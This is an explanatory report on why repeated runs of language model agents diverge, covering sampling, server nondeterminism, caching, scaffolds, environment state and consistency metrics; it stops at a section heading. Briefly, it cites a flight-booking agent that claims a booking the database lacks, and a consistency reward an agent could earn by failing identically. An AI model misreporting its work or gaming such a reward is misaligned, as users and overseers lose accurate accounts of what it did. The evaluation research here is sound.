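# How Small Early Differences Grow Over the Runs of Language Model Agents

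## How a language model agent runs and where two runs can part

A language model is a program that takes in text and generates more text, one small piece at a time. A language model agent uses such a model for a task that takes several actions, such as fixing a bug, booking a flight or settling a customer's complaint. The model requests an action, other software carries it out and sends back the result, and the model uses that result when generating its next request. A run is one execution of an agent on one task, from the first prompt to the end.

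Two runs of the same agent on the same task often differ. They may differ only in wording, or one may issue a refund while the other passes the customer to a human. Small differences can grow because an agent works in a loop, where each output becomes part of the input to every later step.

### The loop

An online shop might use a language model agent for customer support. A customer writes that order A173 arrived broken and asks for a refund. The software around the model, known as the scaffold, builds an input from standing instructions, descriptions of the tools (look up an order, read the refund policy, issue a refund, escalate to a human) and the customer's message. The model then generates text that includes a request to look up order A173. The scaffold parses this request and queries the shop's database, which returns the delivery date and the price. This reply is called an observation.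 The scaffold adds the request and the observation to the history, which is the text of earlier steps, and sends the longer input back to the model.

One turn of this loop is a step. The model might request the refund policy on the second step and issue the refund on the third, changing a row in the database. On the fourth, it might write to the customer without requesting a tool, and the run ends.

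*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Each new input normally contains the whole previous input, with new material added at the end, so a stray phrase from step 2 is still there at step 20. When the history grows too long, the scaffold replaces it with a shorter version.

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give the loop a compact notation. With *t* for the number of the step, it reads:

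$$S_t \to Y_t \to A_t \to O_t \to S_{t+1}$$

- $S_t$ is the state before the step: the user's goal, the history, any stored or retrieved documents, the available tools, and the environment state $E_t$, meaning the condition of the databases, files or web pages that the agent acts on.
- $Y_t$ is the model's output.
- $A_t = \text{Parse}(Y_t)$ is the action that the scaffold extracts from that output.
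- $O_t = \mathcal{E}(A_t; E_t)$ is the observation. It depends on the environment state as well as on the action, so the same query can bring back different answers on different days.
- $S_{t+1}$ is the state after the scaffold has extended the history and the action has had its effect on the environment.

A difference can enter at any of these arrows.

### Sampled tokens and temperature

The most familiar source of variation is the way a model chooses its words. Models generate text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

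$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token *i* and *T* is the temperature, a setting usually chosen by whoever runs the model. The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities. A low temperature concentrates probability on the top-scoring token, while a high one spreads it across more tokens.

Hydari and Iqbal work through a refund case with four candidates for the next token: look up the order (score 2.5), escalate the case (1.35), ask a clarifying question (1.0) and deny the request (−1.0). A real model would use several tokens for each of these, but the arithmetic is the same. The last column below, calculated from Hydari and Iqbal's probabilities, gives the chance that two independent runs make different choices at this point.

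| Temperature | Look up | Escalate | Ask | Deny | Two runs differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 | 24% |
| 1.0 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 | 53% |
| 2.0 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 | 68% |

A run that uses random sampling can still be repeatable. The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed. If two runs share the seed, the model, the input and the exact arithmetic, they draw the same tokens. In practice, the input and the arithmetic are the hardest to keep identical.

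### Why temperature zero does not make hosted models repeat themselves

At temperature zero, the software always takes the top-scoring token instead of drawing one at random. Hosted models generally still do not repeat their outputs exactly, even though removing the random draw should make them do so. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that agent runs also vary at this setting.

The problem starts with rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by Horace He and colleagues, reports that a graphics processor repeated the same matrix multiplication on the same data a thousand times and produced identical bits every time. The paper rejects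 the common explanation that the order varies because graphics processors run many calculations at once and add up the results in whatever order they finish.

Horace He and colleagues say batching causes a model to give different answers to the same prompt at temperature zero. A server processes requests from many users together, and its low-level arithmetic routines add numbers in a different order depending on how many requests are in the batch. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which no single user can see or control. The scores for a given prompt therefore shift very slightly from one call to the next. The shift usually doesn't affect the output, but when two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one scores higher, and the model then continues from a different text. In their test, 1,000 temperature-zero answers to one prompt included 80 different versions.

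*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that a model's responses can also change with the number and version of the graphics processors it runs on. It also found that in reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, a rounding difference in the early tokens can lead to a different chain.

Runs can differ even when the server has no other users, as *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) shows for agents. Servers save time by caching intermediate results for text they have already processed. Agents depend heavily on this cache because they resend almost the same history at every step. The experiment used 80 tool-use tasks and ran one request at a time, at temperature zero and with a fixed seed. Repeated runs matched in every token across ten configurations when cache reuse was off. Turning it on changed trajectories,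 because reading stored results and recomputing them involve slightly different arithmetic.

The experiment also shows that the cache was much more likely to change the chosen token when the top two scores were nearly tied. In a compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B, it changed the token at 5 of the 9 positions where the scores were within 0.03 of each other. Where the gap was larger than 3, it changed none of the 8,038 tokens. When the researchers restored the cache to a known state before each test, the variation within each method of computing disappeared. The server was deterministic, but its output depended on what it had processed earlier, which isn't recorded in a user's request.

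Engineers can remove these effects, but doing so slows the model down. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the routines so that batch size no longer affects the order of addition. All 1,000 answers then came out the same, but a test job that had taken 26 seconds took 42. The developers of SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, reduced the slowdown to about 34 percent, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). *LLM-42* (2026) reports that on shared servers, a single request that needs exact repetition can force its whole batch through the slower routines, which cut throughput by 56 percent in one test. The paper suggests this as a reason why operators mostly reserve deterministic modes for debugging and verification. *CoRun* (2026) instead controls the size and shape of each batch, and reports 15 to 324 percent more throughput than with the rewritten routines.

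The existing deterministic modes do not cover every case either. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines inference as deterministic only if, with the model and its deployment fixed, two requests with the same prompt and the same starting sampler state produce bit-identical scores at every position both reach. The team tested the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM, another serving program, while varying the batches, how the server split up the prompt and the use of the cache. With Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four configurations passed every comparison. With Gemma 3 4B, all four failed some comparisons of every kind. The team's own engine, which comes with a machine-checked proof, passed every comparison but runs more slowly than the ordinary modes of either program. A mismatch in the scores does not always change a token, so the text would differ less often than the scores did.

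People who run their own servers can get close to exact repetition if they accept the slowdown, but customers of a hosted model mostly cannot because, as *HippoCamp* (2026) notes, commercial providers do not fully reveal how they serve their models. Some hosted models also don't let customers set the temperature. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set it to zero for the agents they tested, except for the reasoning models, which lacked the setting and had to run at their providers' defaults.

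### Differences that enter outside the model

Even a perfectly repeatable model would give different outputs for different inputs, and the scaffold does not always build the same input twice. Bolin describes a bug in Codex that listed some tools in an inconsistent order. Bolin was concerned that reordering the list causes cache misses, but it also changes the model's input. External tool servers can change the list of tools during a run. A date in the prompt, a different page from a document search or a new summary of a long history also changes the input.

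Runs can also part when the scaffold parses the model's output. If the output breaks the expected format, the scaffold may ask again, fall back on a default or give up. *ARIA* (2026), an agent framework for testing car infotainment systems, ran six test scenarios five times each. Three gave the same result every time. In two others, four runs reached the correct verdict and the fifth stopped with an error because it had used up its retries. Runs of the same scenario that reached a verdict agreed on it, so most of the variation was in whether a run finished. Time and memory limits can also cut a run short. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents, recalibrated those limits for version 4.0 and saw fewer of the timeouts and errors that had been adding noise to the scores.

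The environment can also differ between runs. Web pages change, databases fill up and services go down. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) found that even benchmark test environments drift after release as the outside software they rely on changes. One run can also change the environment for the next. If the first run refunds order A173 and nobody resets the database, the second run starts with that order already refunded.

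In tests of customer service agents, a second language model often plays the customer. That model also samples its words, so the agent may face an angry customer in one run and a vague one in the next. A third model may mark the result. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) measured variation across reruns and variation in marking separately. Three complete reruns, each with a fresh environment and a fresh simulated user, gave success rates with a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 0.7 for Kimi 2.6. Marking one fixed set of trajectories three times gave standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.79 points, respectively. Some of the apparent variation between runs can therefore come from the marking. These success rates are averages over a whole benchmark, so they can stay steady while individual tasks switch between success and failure.

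### Four levels of difference

Two runs can differ in their text, their actions, the environment state they leave behind, or their outcome, which here means whether the run meets the task's success criteria. Pass-all-*k*, the chance that all *k* runs of a task succeed, depends only on outcomes.

A difference at one level does not always cause a difference at the next. In the refund example, one run might open with "Let me find your order" and the other with "I'm sorry to hear that", but both might then take the same action and look up A173. Or one run might read the refund policy before looking up the order, and the other afterwards. The order of the actions differs, but both actions only read data, so the database is the same at the end. Or one run might leave an internal note on the customer's ticket while the other does not. The two databases then differ, but both runs succeed if the task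 asks only for a processed refund and a resolved ticket.

Other small differences affect the rest of the run. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a database query that selects customers whose status is "active" in one run and "active" or "pending" in another. One extra word changes which records the query returns, and every later step builds on those records.

Two runs can also end with the same text but different results. Both refund runs might tell the customer that the money is on its way, although the payment failed in one of them. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes this distinction with a flight-booking agent, which may say it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. Anthropic calls the final state of the environment the "outcome". Its sample test for a refund agent checks the messages, tool calls and database records separately.

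In *Same Request, Different Answer*, switching between cached and recomputed results changed the text of 45 percent of the answers to 500 school-level maths problems. It changed whether the answer was correct on only 12 problems, some for the better and some for the worse. Each problem took a single response with no tools, so a change in wording had no later steps to affect.

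## How soon identical runs part and how alike their actions stay

Researchers locate the point where two runs separate in two ways. First-token divergence is the position of the first token at which the trajectories differ. With $t^i_k$ for the *k*-th token of run *i*, the first-token divergence of runs *i* and *j* is:

$$\tau_{\text{div}}(i,j) = \min\{k : t^i_k \neq t^j_k\}$$

First-action divergence is the first step at which the runs take different actions. Their text usually differs before their actions do. Neither the first difference in text nor the first difference in actions shows whether the runs become similar again later.

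### The first different word

A team at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm collected 60,000 agent runs for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. The runs were on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks in which an agent must fix a reported problem in an open-source project and automated tests check the fix. The team used three models from 2025: Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model; DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B with further training for coding; and Devstral 2, a larger coding model. Each model attempted every task ten times for each combination of two scaffolds and two temperatures (zero and the temperature its developers recommend). Both scaffolds kept the full history throughout a run, so the results may not apply to products that summarise long histories.

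The runs diverged almost immediately. With DeepSWE-preview in the team's own scaffold, the median first difference came at token 5 at temperature 1.0 and token 56 at temperature zero. With Qwen3-32B, it came at token 9 at temperature 0.6 and token 32 at temperature zero. Temperature zero delays the first difference but does not prevent it, because the arithmetic on a server still varies from call to call.

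Even a small chance of differing at each token makes an early first difference likely, as a rough calculation shows. If two runs that have matched so far have the same chance of differing at every new token, a median first difference at token 5 implies a chance of about 13 percent per token, and a median at token 56 implies about 1.2 percent. Even at the lower rate, two runs have a 99.8 percent chance of differing somewhere in their first 500 tokens. Real chances vary from token to token, but a long text has many places where the runs can first differ. An early first difference is therefore weak evidence of how far the runs will separate afterwards.

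The team scored each combination of model, scaffold and temperature ten times on the whole benchmark. The gap between the best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. For example, Qwen3-32B in the R2E-Gym scaffold at temperature 0.6 solved 21.4 percent of the tasks in its worst round and 26.4 percent in its best, so a developer who ran the benchmark once could have reported either figure.

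For every pairing of model and scaffold, scores varied at least as much at temperature zero as at the recommended temperature. For DeepSWE-preview in the team's scaffold, the standard deviation was 1.0 points at both temperatures, although the first difference between runs came about eleven times later at temperature zero. The lower temperature also cut the model's average score from 31.4 to 20.4 percent, which complicates the comparison. Still, the results give no sign that runs that diverge later have steadier scores.

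The spread determines how many runs a fair comparison needs. If the scores have standard deviation σ and the true difference between two agents is δ, the usual formula for comparing two averages gives the number of rounds each agent needs:

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. With the median standard deviation of 1.5 points in these experiments, detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 rounds per agent. A 1-point gain takes 36 rounds, and a 5-point gain takes 2.

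### Did one word decide the outcome?

The team illustrates its findings with a task from Django, a Python web framework. Django's Paginator class splits a long list into pages, and the agent had to add a method that lets a program loop over those pages directly. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. At token 94, one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code".

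The first run then searched inside a single file, while the second searched a whole directory. The first run found the right file but inserted the new method in the wrong place, which broke the file's syntax, and the run failed. The second run examined the code more carefully, found the right place and succeeded.

This small difference may have cascaded into opposite outcomes, as the team describes, but one success and one failure cannot establish that. If the model solved this task half the time however its reasoning began, two runs would end differently half the time, and each such pair would still have a first word at which they differed. The narrower search also led to the right file, and the error that broke the code came later. To show that the wording mattered, researchers would have to restart the agent many times from each version of token 94 and compare the success rates.

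The team also expects differences to grow as runs get longer, because each new token depends on all the earlier ones. This conjecture is reasonable, but the team did not compare shorter runs with longer ones to test it.

### How often the actions differ

Runs whose text diverges within the first few words can still take the same actions. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) measured how often this happens on 200 questions from HotpotQA. Each question requires facts from two paragraphs, mixed with eight irrelevant ones. The agent could search for titles, retrieve a text or finish with an answer. Four models answered every question ten times at temperature 0.7, for a total of 8,000 runs. Three of the models date from the second half of 2025, and the fourth, Llama 3.1 70B, from 2024.

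| Model | Distinct action sequences per ten runs | Accuracy | Accuracy on questions with 1–2 sequences | Accuracy on questions with 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.3 | 81.5% | 86.4% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5 | 2.4 | 79.6% | 85.9% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.2 | 72.2% | 86.5% | 41.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.2 | 73.7% | 82.3% | 64.7% |

Llama's runs also diverged early more often than Claude's or GPT-5's. They had taken different actions by the second step on 50.5 percent of the questions, compared with 4 to 6 percent for the other two models.

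Another result in the same study is hard to reconcile with these figures. On 100 of the questions, pairs of Claude runs agreed at step 2 only 74 percent of the time, which could not happen if runs had diverged on so few questions by then. The two measures probably define "the same action" differently. For example, one may compare only the tools, while the other also compares the search queries. The contrast between Llama and the newer models appears in both measures, but the exact percentages depend on the definition.

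In a small test, each model answered 20 of the questions five times at temperature zero. Claude and Gemini took the same sequence of actions in all five runs of every question, while GPT-5 averaged 1.4 different sequences per question and Llama averaged 2.3. The agents had only three possible actions, which left few ways for a change in wording to change their behaviour, so agents with more tools may be less consistent.

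The table also shows that all four models were more accurate on the questions where their runs agreed. Much of this is due to difficulty, because hard questions cause both more errors and more varied searches. Mehta estimated each question's difficulty from the average accuracy of all four models and compared questions of similar difficulty. Among easy questions, the accuracy gap between consistent and inconsistent ones shrank to 16.5 points for Gemini, 11.2 for Llama and 6.8 for GPT-5, and it disappeared for Claude. With difficulty held constant, the link between consistency and accuracy was moderate for Gemini, weak for GPT-5 and Llama, and absent for Claude. Disagreement between runs is a useful sign that a question is hard for the model, but these results do not show that it causes the errors.

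### What happens after runs part

The step at which runs first differ is also a poor predictor of how much they vary overall. In *Consistency Amplifies*, Mehta (2026) ran ten SWE-bench tasks five times each. Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs first differed at step 3.2 on average and GPT-5's at step 3.4, but GPT-5's runs varied about twice as much. Ten tasks are too few for a precise comparison, but the result fits the evidence from the 60,000 coding runs.

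In *AgentDiff*, Zhang and Guo (2026) made a small change to each question that left its answer the same, then compared the new run with the original step by step. They did not repeat identical runs. Some changes paraphrased the question or replaced words with synonyms, while others only reordered it, reformatted it or added an irrelevant sentence. In 1,800 runs of Qwen2.5-14B, a model from 2024, paraphrases and synonyms left the first action the same but changed the reasoning that followed.

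They scored how similar the reasoning was at each step. From the second step on, runs with paraphrases or synonyms resembled the originals less than runs with changes in presentation did. The gap widened from 0.056 at step 2 to 0.093 at step 3, then levelled off at 0.088 at step 4.

This pattern may not be general. In a wider set of models, Zhang and Guo found that paraphrases and synonyms affected more of the later steps than changes of presentation did on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, but they found no clear difference on harder maths problems or on HotpotQA. A paraphrase is also a larger disturbance than a rounding error, and it stays in the input at every later step. The experiment therefore shows that runs can drift apart after the same first action, but not how fast identical runs separate.

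In *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026) studied a working Adobe product, an agent that answers questions about product documentation. They ran 739 questions ten times each, which gives 45 pairs of answers per question and 33,255 pairs in total. A language model judged that the two answers differed in meaning in 8,092 pairs, about 24 percent. It judged that the rest matched in meaning, though their wording typically varied.

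For the pairs that ended differently, Gupta and colleagues looked for the first step at which the runs had acted differently:

- In 43.9 percent, the runs first differed in their searches. The most common difference was the number of searches the agent launched at once in the first round, which accounted for 20.1 percent of the pairs.
- In 17.0 percent, they first differed in their reasoning.
- In 12.2 percent, one run took extra steps.
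- In 5.9 percent, they chose different tools or document collections.
- In 18.0 percent, the runs had followed the same path and only the final answer differed. In 185 of these pairs, the two answers contradicted each other on a matter of fact.

These percentages depend on the thresholds the researchers chose for counting two searches or two pieces of reasoning as different. The analysis also leaves out the pairs of runs that ended alike. Many of those may also have begun with different numbers of searches, in which case an early difference in searching would often be harmless. Judging how much it matters would require knowing how often runs that search differently still reach the same answer.

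### Same tools, different arguments

The tool an agent calls and the arguments it supplies can vary separately. In a request to send an email, the arguments include the recipient and the text. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) compared variation in tools and arguments across 1,140 runs, in which six models each attempted 19 office-style tasks ten times at temperature 1.0. The models, which included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3, date from 2024 and the first half of 2025. The simulated tools always gave the same reply to the same request, so all the variation came from the models.

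Yagubyan compared the order of tools in two runs by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one run's list of tools into the other's, then dividing by the length of the longer list. Subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity score, which averaged 0.87. The score for arguments was the share of values that two runs had in common at the same step, and it averaged only 0.69. Vague requests, such as asking for help to prepare for tomorrow's meetings, lowered the argument score to 0.52. When two runs differed, they first did so within the first two steps about 60 percent of the time, which is unsurprising because even the harder tasks took only three tool calls on average.

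Only the stability of the tool order predicted success. Where the order was most stable, 90.2 percent of runs were correct, compared with 61.2 percent where it was least stable. Variation in the arguments had no significant relation to correctness. Yagubyan concludes that differences in arguments, such as "Alice" in one run and "alice" in another, are mostly harmless.

The marking scheme may explain part of this result. Any run that skipped a required tool counted as incorrect, but the scheme checked only some key arguments, and only against broad patterns. Vague tasks also had less stable tool sequences and arguments, so differences between tasks may explain some of the link with success.

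In medicine, the arguments can matter most. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran agents five times on each of 50 tasks that can involve writing to a patient's record. They used two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B, in compressed versions that a hospital could run on its own hardware. With Llama at temperature 0.7, the agent placed an order in at least one run on 43 of the tasks. On 28 of these, its runs recorded different values, doses or laboratory tests for the same patient. On 26 of the 43, it placed an order in some runs and none in others, although it may have been wrong to place a few of those orders.

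These models were weak. At that setting, Llama passed only 18 percent of its runs and Qwen 30 percent. Qwen never varied the clinical content of an order. The rates will not apply to stronger systems. The study still shows that whether a difference in arguments is harmless depends on the task, since a new search phrase may return the same page, but a new dose is a different treatment.

Rabanser and colleagues tested the newest models in this group of studies, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They ran 15 models five times per task on GAIA, a set of research and file-handling questions, and on airline tasks from τ-bench, a simulation of customer service. Repeated runs used a similar mix of action types but varied more in the order of the actions. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because larger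 models know more ways to solve a task. Even the newest models were inconsistent in whether they succeeded at the same task.

This partly conflicts with Yagubyan's finding that the order of tools was fairly stable. The difference may come from the tasks, because two or three calls can be ordered in only a few ways, while a longer research task allows many more.

### Measuring two runs that book the same trip

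Whether two runs look alike can depend on the measure. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (Abichandani, Chong and colleagues, 2026) describes one run that books a hotel, then a flight, and confirms the trip. Another does the same but books the flight first. If the bookings are the same, the runs differ for two steps but end in the same environment state.

Their own measure adds up disagreement over the course of two runs. A language model compares the actions at each step and gives the pair a score *d* of 0 if they are equivalent, 1 if they contradict each other and 0.5 if the relation is unclear. Later steps count for less:

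$$U = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, d(a_t, a'_t)\right]$$

Here $a_t$ and $a'_t$ are the actions of the two runs at step *t*, counting from zero, and γ is a discount, which the researchers set to 0.8. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over pairs of runs from the same starting point. The measure compares only actions at the same step, so it never compares the two hotel bookings. It counts the first two steps as contradictory and the confirmations as equivalent.

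The table applies this and other measures to the example, treating the confirmation as a third action.

| Measure | Result for the two runs |
|---|---|
| First-action divergence | Step 1 |
| Distinct action sequences | 2, the most that two runs can have |
| Agreement step by step | 1 step of 3 |
| Similarity of order (edits) | 0.33 |
| Similarity of the mix of actions | 1.00 |
| Recursive Semantic Divergence | 1.8 out of a possible 2.44 |
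| Final environment state | Identical |

A traveller who cares only about the trip would want the last row. Someone who must audit the agent or recover from a crash may also care about the order. If both runs stopped after the first step, one would leave only a hotel booking and the other only a flight. The order would also matter if the flight might sell out while the agent was booking the hotel.

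Recursive Semantic Divergence can give a warning at any step before the run ends, which is a practical advantage over the other measures. To make this possible, Abichandani and colleagues trained a small network to estimate it from the history so far. Its main weakness is that the comparison treats any change of tool as a conflict. In a check of 695 pairs of actions that used different tools, the judging model, GPT-4.1, classified every pair as a contradiction. An agent that reads a refund policy before looking up an order would therefore seem to contradict one that does the same two things in reverse order.

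Some measures also depend on the number of runs. Adding runs can raise but never lower the count of distinct sequences or the share of tasks on which runs ever differ, so figures from five and ten runs are not comparable. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore also report the share of pairs that differ, whose expected value does not change with more runs. For Llama at temperature 0.7, all 43 tasks with orders showed some difference across five runs, but the average disagreement between two runs was 78 percent.

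### Why consistent agents can be wrong

Agreement between runs shows that a model tends to make the same choices, whether or not they are right. Repeated runs share the same model, instructions and tools, so if the model assigns high probability to a misreading of the task, nearly every run will contain it.

The score that Rabanser and colleagues use for consistency of outcomes makes this explicit. For a task on which a share $\hat{p}$ of the runs succeed, it is:

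$$(2\hat{p} - 1)^2$$

The score is 1 when all five runs succeed or all five fail. It is 0.36 when one run's outcome differs from the other four. On the leaderboard in Princeton University's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, an agent that solved 32.1 percent of its tasks had an average score of 0.69, slightly above the 0.65 of an agent that solved 80.8 percent. The weaker agent was consistent largely because it kept failing the same tasks.

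Stronger models can also be consistently wrong. In the HotpotQA experiment, Mehta found that 61 percent of Claude's errors, and 25 percent of Llama's, came on questions where the model's ten runs followed no more than two action sequences. Some of these errors were correct answers marked wrong, such as "Pasek and Paul" when the expected answer was "Pasek & Paul". Mehta estimates that this marking problem explains about 30 percent of the consistent errors on the hardest questions. On the ten coding tasks in *Consistency Amplifies*, 71 percent of Claude's failures came from making the same wrong assumption in every run.

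Taking the most common answer from repeated runs does little to reduce such errors. With three runs, it raised accuracy on HotpotQA by at most 2 points. Answering only when all three runs agreed worked better. Claude, GPT-5 and Llama were then right on 87 to 88 percent of the questions they answered, but they left 38 to 46 percent of all questions unanswered. The runs agreed on the remaining errors, so a user relying on agreement would have had no warning of them.

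Runs can also have the same outcome but take different actions. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that on 22 of the 43 medical tasks where Llama placed orders, all five runs failed but did not all place the same orders. The agent would appear perfectly consistent on those tasks if only success were measured.

Training an agent to be consistent can also reinforce its failures. Abichandani and colleagues used their measure as a reward for small Qwen models, and in most of their tests the models made more progress on tasks and varied less between runs. On one airline task, however, the training made the model fail more often. Its average progress fell from 0.375 to 0.125, and the standard deviation between runs fell from 0.518 to 0.354. The reward did not depend on whether the agent completed the task, so an agent that always failed in the same way could in principle have earned the highest score.

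## What the environment's responses add to a small difference

An early action can affect later steps through the history that the model reads and through the environment state that the action has changed. Suppose a customer asks about order A173 and the support agent looks up A137 by mistake. The database returns someone else's order, and that reply stays in the history at every later step. If the agent then refunds A137, it also changes the shop's database. Deleting the mistake from the history would stop the model from reading about the wrong order, but it would not reverse the refund.

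### Separating the two channels

In an ordinary run, an action often changes the history and the environment state together, so researchers cannot tell from the outcome alone which mattered. They can separate the two effects by stopping a run at some step, saving everything, and continuing it many times from there. In some continuations they alter only the history, and in others only the state. They need many continuations because even two that start out identical can end differently.

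Let $Q(H, E)$ be the chance of success when the agent continues with history *H* from environment state *E*, and let $H'$ and $E'$ be the altered versions. The effects are then:

- history alone: $Q(H', E) - Q(H, E)$
- state alone: $Q(H, E') - Q(H, E)$
- both together: $Q(H', E') - Q(H, E)$

The separate effects need not add up to the joint effect. A record of the mistaken refund is useful if the refund really happened, because the model can notice the mistake and try to correct it, but the record is misleading if the researchers have restored the database.

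Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) warn about this kind of mismatch in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*. If researchers correct an error in the history but leave the damage it caused, the history no longer matches the environment the agent acts on, and the comparison measures only the direct effect of the text. To measure the full effect of the error, they must branch the run before the error happens or change the history and the state together. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also argue that nobody can establish the cause of a failure just by reading a finished transcript, and this objection applies to the two Django runs as well.

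### Agents that inherit their own work

Coding agents that build on their own earlier fixes show how strong the state channel can be. Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026), in *ChainSWE*, assembled 100 chains of real bugs from 54 Python projects. Nearly all the chains contain three bugs, which affect overlapping code. Seven models worked through them under three conditions:

- **Reset repository.** Before each bug, the researchers restored the project and applied the human developers' fixes for the earlier bugs.
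- **Inherited repository.** The agent's own earlier fixes stayed in place, whether right or wrong, but the history started afresh for each bug.
- **Inherited repository and history.** The agent also kept the record of its work on the earlier bugs.

On average, the agents fixed 58.9 percent of the bugs with a reset repository and 36.5 percent with an inherited one. The gap opened up along the chain, as these three models show:

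| Model | Repository | First bug | Second bug | Third bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Reset | 61.2% | 70.4% | 75.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | Inherited | 62.5% | 40.5% | 28.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Reset | 60.0% | 68.0% | 72.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Inherited | 60.0% | 38.0% | 24.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Reset | 44.3% | 48.8% | 53.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Inherited | 44.7% | 24.7% | 15.1% |

The first bug serves as a check because the agent starts from the same code in both conditions, and the results are almost equal. Later bugs were slightly easier when the repository was reset, so their difficulty cannot explain the decline.

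When the history was kept as well, the models fixed 36.9 percent of bugs on average, almost the same share as without it. GPT-5.5 rose from 42.2 to 46.8 percent, but for the other models the history did little to make up for the state of the code.

The earlier fixes usually did harm by changing too little. In one chain from MONAI, a library for medical imaging, the developers' fix covered five files, but the agent edited only the two named in the bug report. The agent later made the right change for another bug but still failed a test, because the test relied on the changes missing from the earlier fix. Agents also sometimes rewrote files they should have left alone. Among the failures that Jin and colleagues could trace to a single shared file, fixes that changed too little outnumbered those that changed too much by roughly nine to one.

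Jin and colleagues attribute 48 percent of the failures on second and third bugs to the inherited code, because the same model had fixed those bugs when it started from a reset repository. This figure is probably too high, because some of the paired runs would have ended differently by chance. Some tests also check for behaviour that no bug report mentioned, so an agent could not have known to prepare for it. The evidence for the drop in the average is stronger, since the drop appeared in all 21 combinations of model and method of managing the history. It would probably be smaller for unrelated bugs, because the bugs in these chains deliberately overlap.

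*EvoClaw* found a similar drop when it tested 12 models on streams of connected development goals. Scores fell from over 80 percent on isolated tasks to at most 38 percent when the agents had to keep building on the same software.

### Changing only what the model reads

Researchers can use summaries to study the history channel, because replacing a long history with a summary changes what the model reads but leaves the environment untouched. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, using AppWorld, a set of simulated apps that an agent operates through code. They took 590 points at which a scaffold had summarised the history and ran 4,640 continuations of up to five actions each, some with the text as it stood just before the summary and others with the summary.

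At the first action, agents given the summary had about 11 more blocked actions per 100 continuations than agents given the fuller text. They also repeated more of their earlier calls, especially from the second action on. In Pakhomov and Nijkamp's reanalysis of the released data, the excess of blocked or repeated actions per continuation was 0.13 after one action and 0.51 after five. The excess grew by an average of a little under 0.1 with each further action, and its growth did not speed up.

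Lost facts do not fully explain this, because an AppWorld agent can query the apps again for anything it has forgotten. Min and colleagues suggest that agents also lose track of where they are in the task. When a run was about to finish, agents with the full history ended it in 66.6 percent of samples, compared with 44.6 percent for agents with a very short summary.

Summaries also made success less consistent. On 168 test tasks, one widely used summarising prompt cut the share of tasks solved in both of two runs from 77.4 to 59.5 percent. The share solved in at least one of the two runs fell less, from 94.0 to 83.3 percent.

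Five actions are too few to show whether the disruption lasts. In *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore ran continuations to the end of the task from each of 197 points, nine with the summary and nine without it. The summary lengthened the rest of the run at 151 points, but by more than five steps at only 12 of them. It lowered the success rate at 47 points, and by more than 50 percentage points at 11 of them.

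Many of the smaller drops could be chance. If the true success rate were 90 percent with or without the summary, the nine runs with it would still do worse about a third of the time. The 11 large drops are less likely to be chance. Even if the true success rate were 50 percent at every point, where chance differences are greatest, only about 3 of the 197 points would show a drop that large. Most changes to the history therefore add at most a few steps to the run, but a small number change the outcome.

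### Deleting one document

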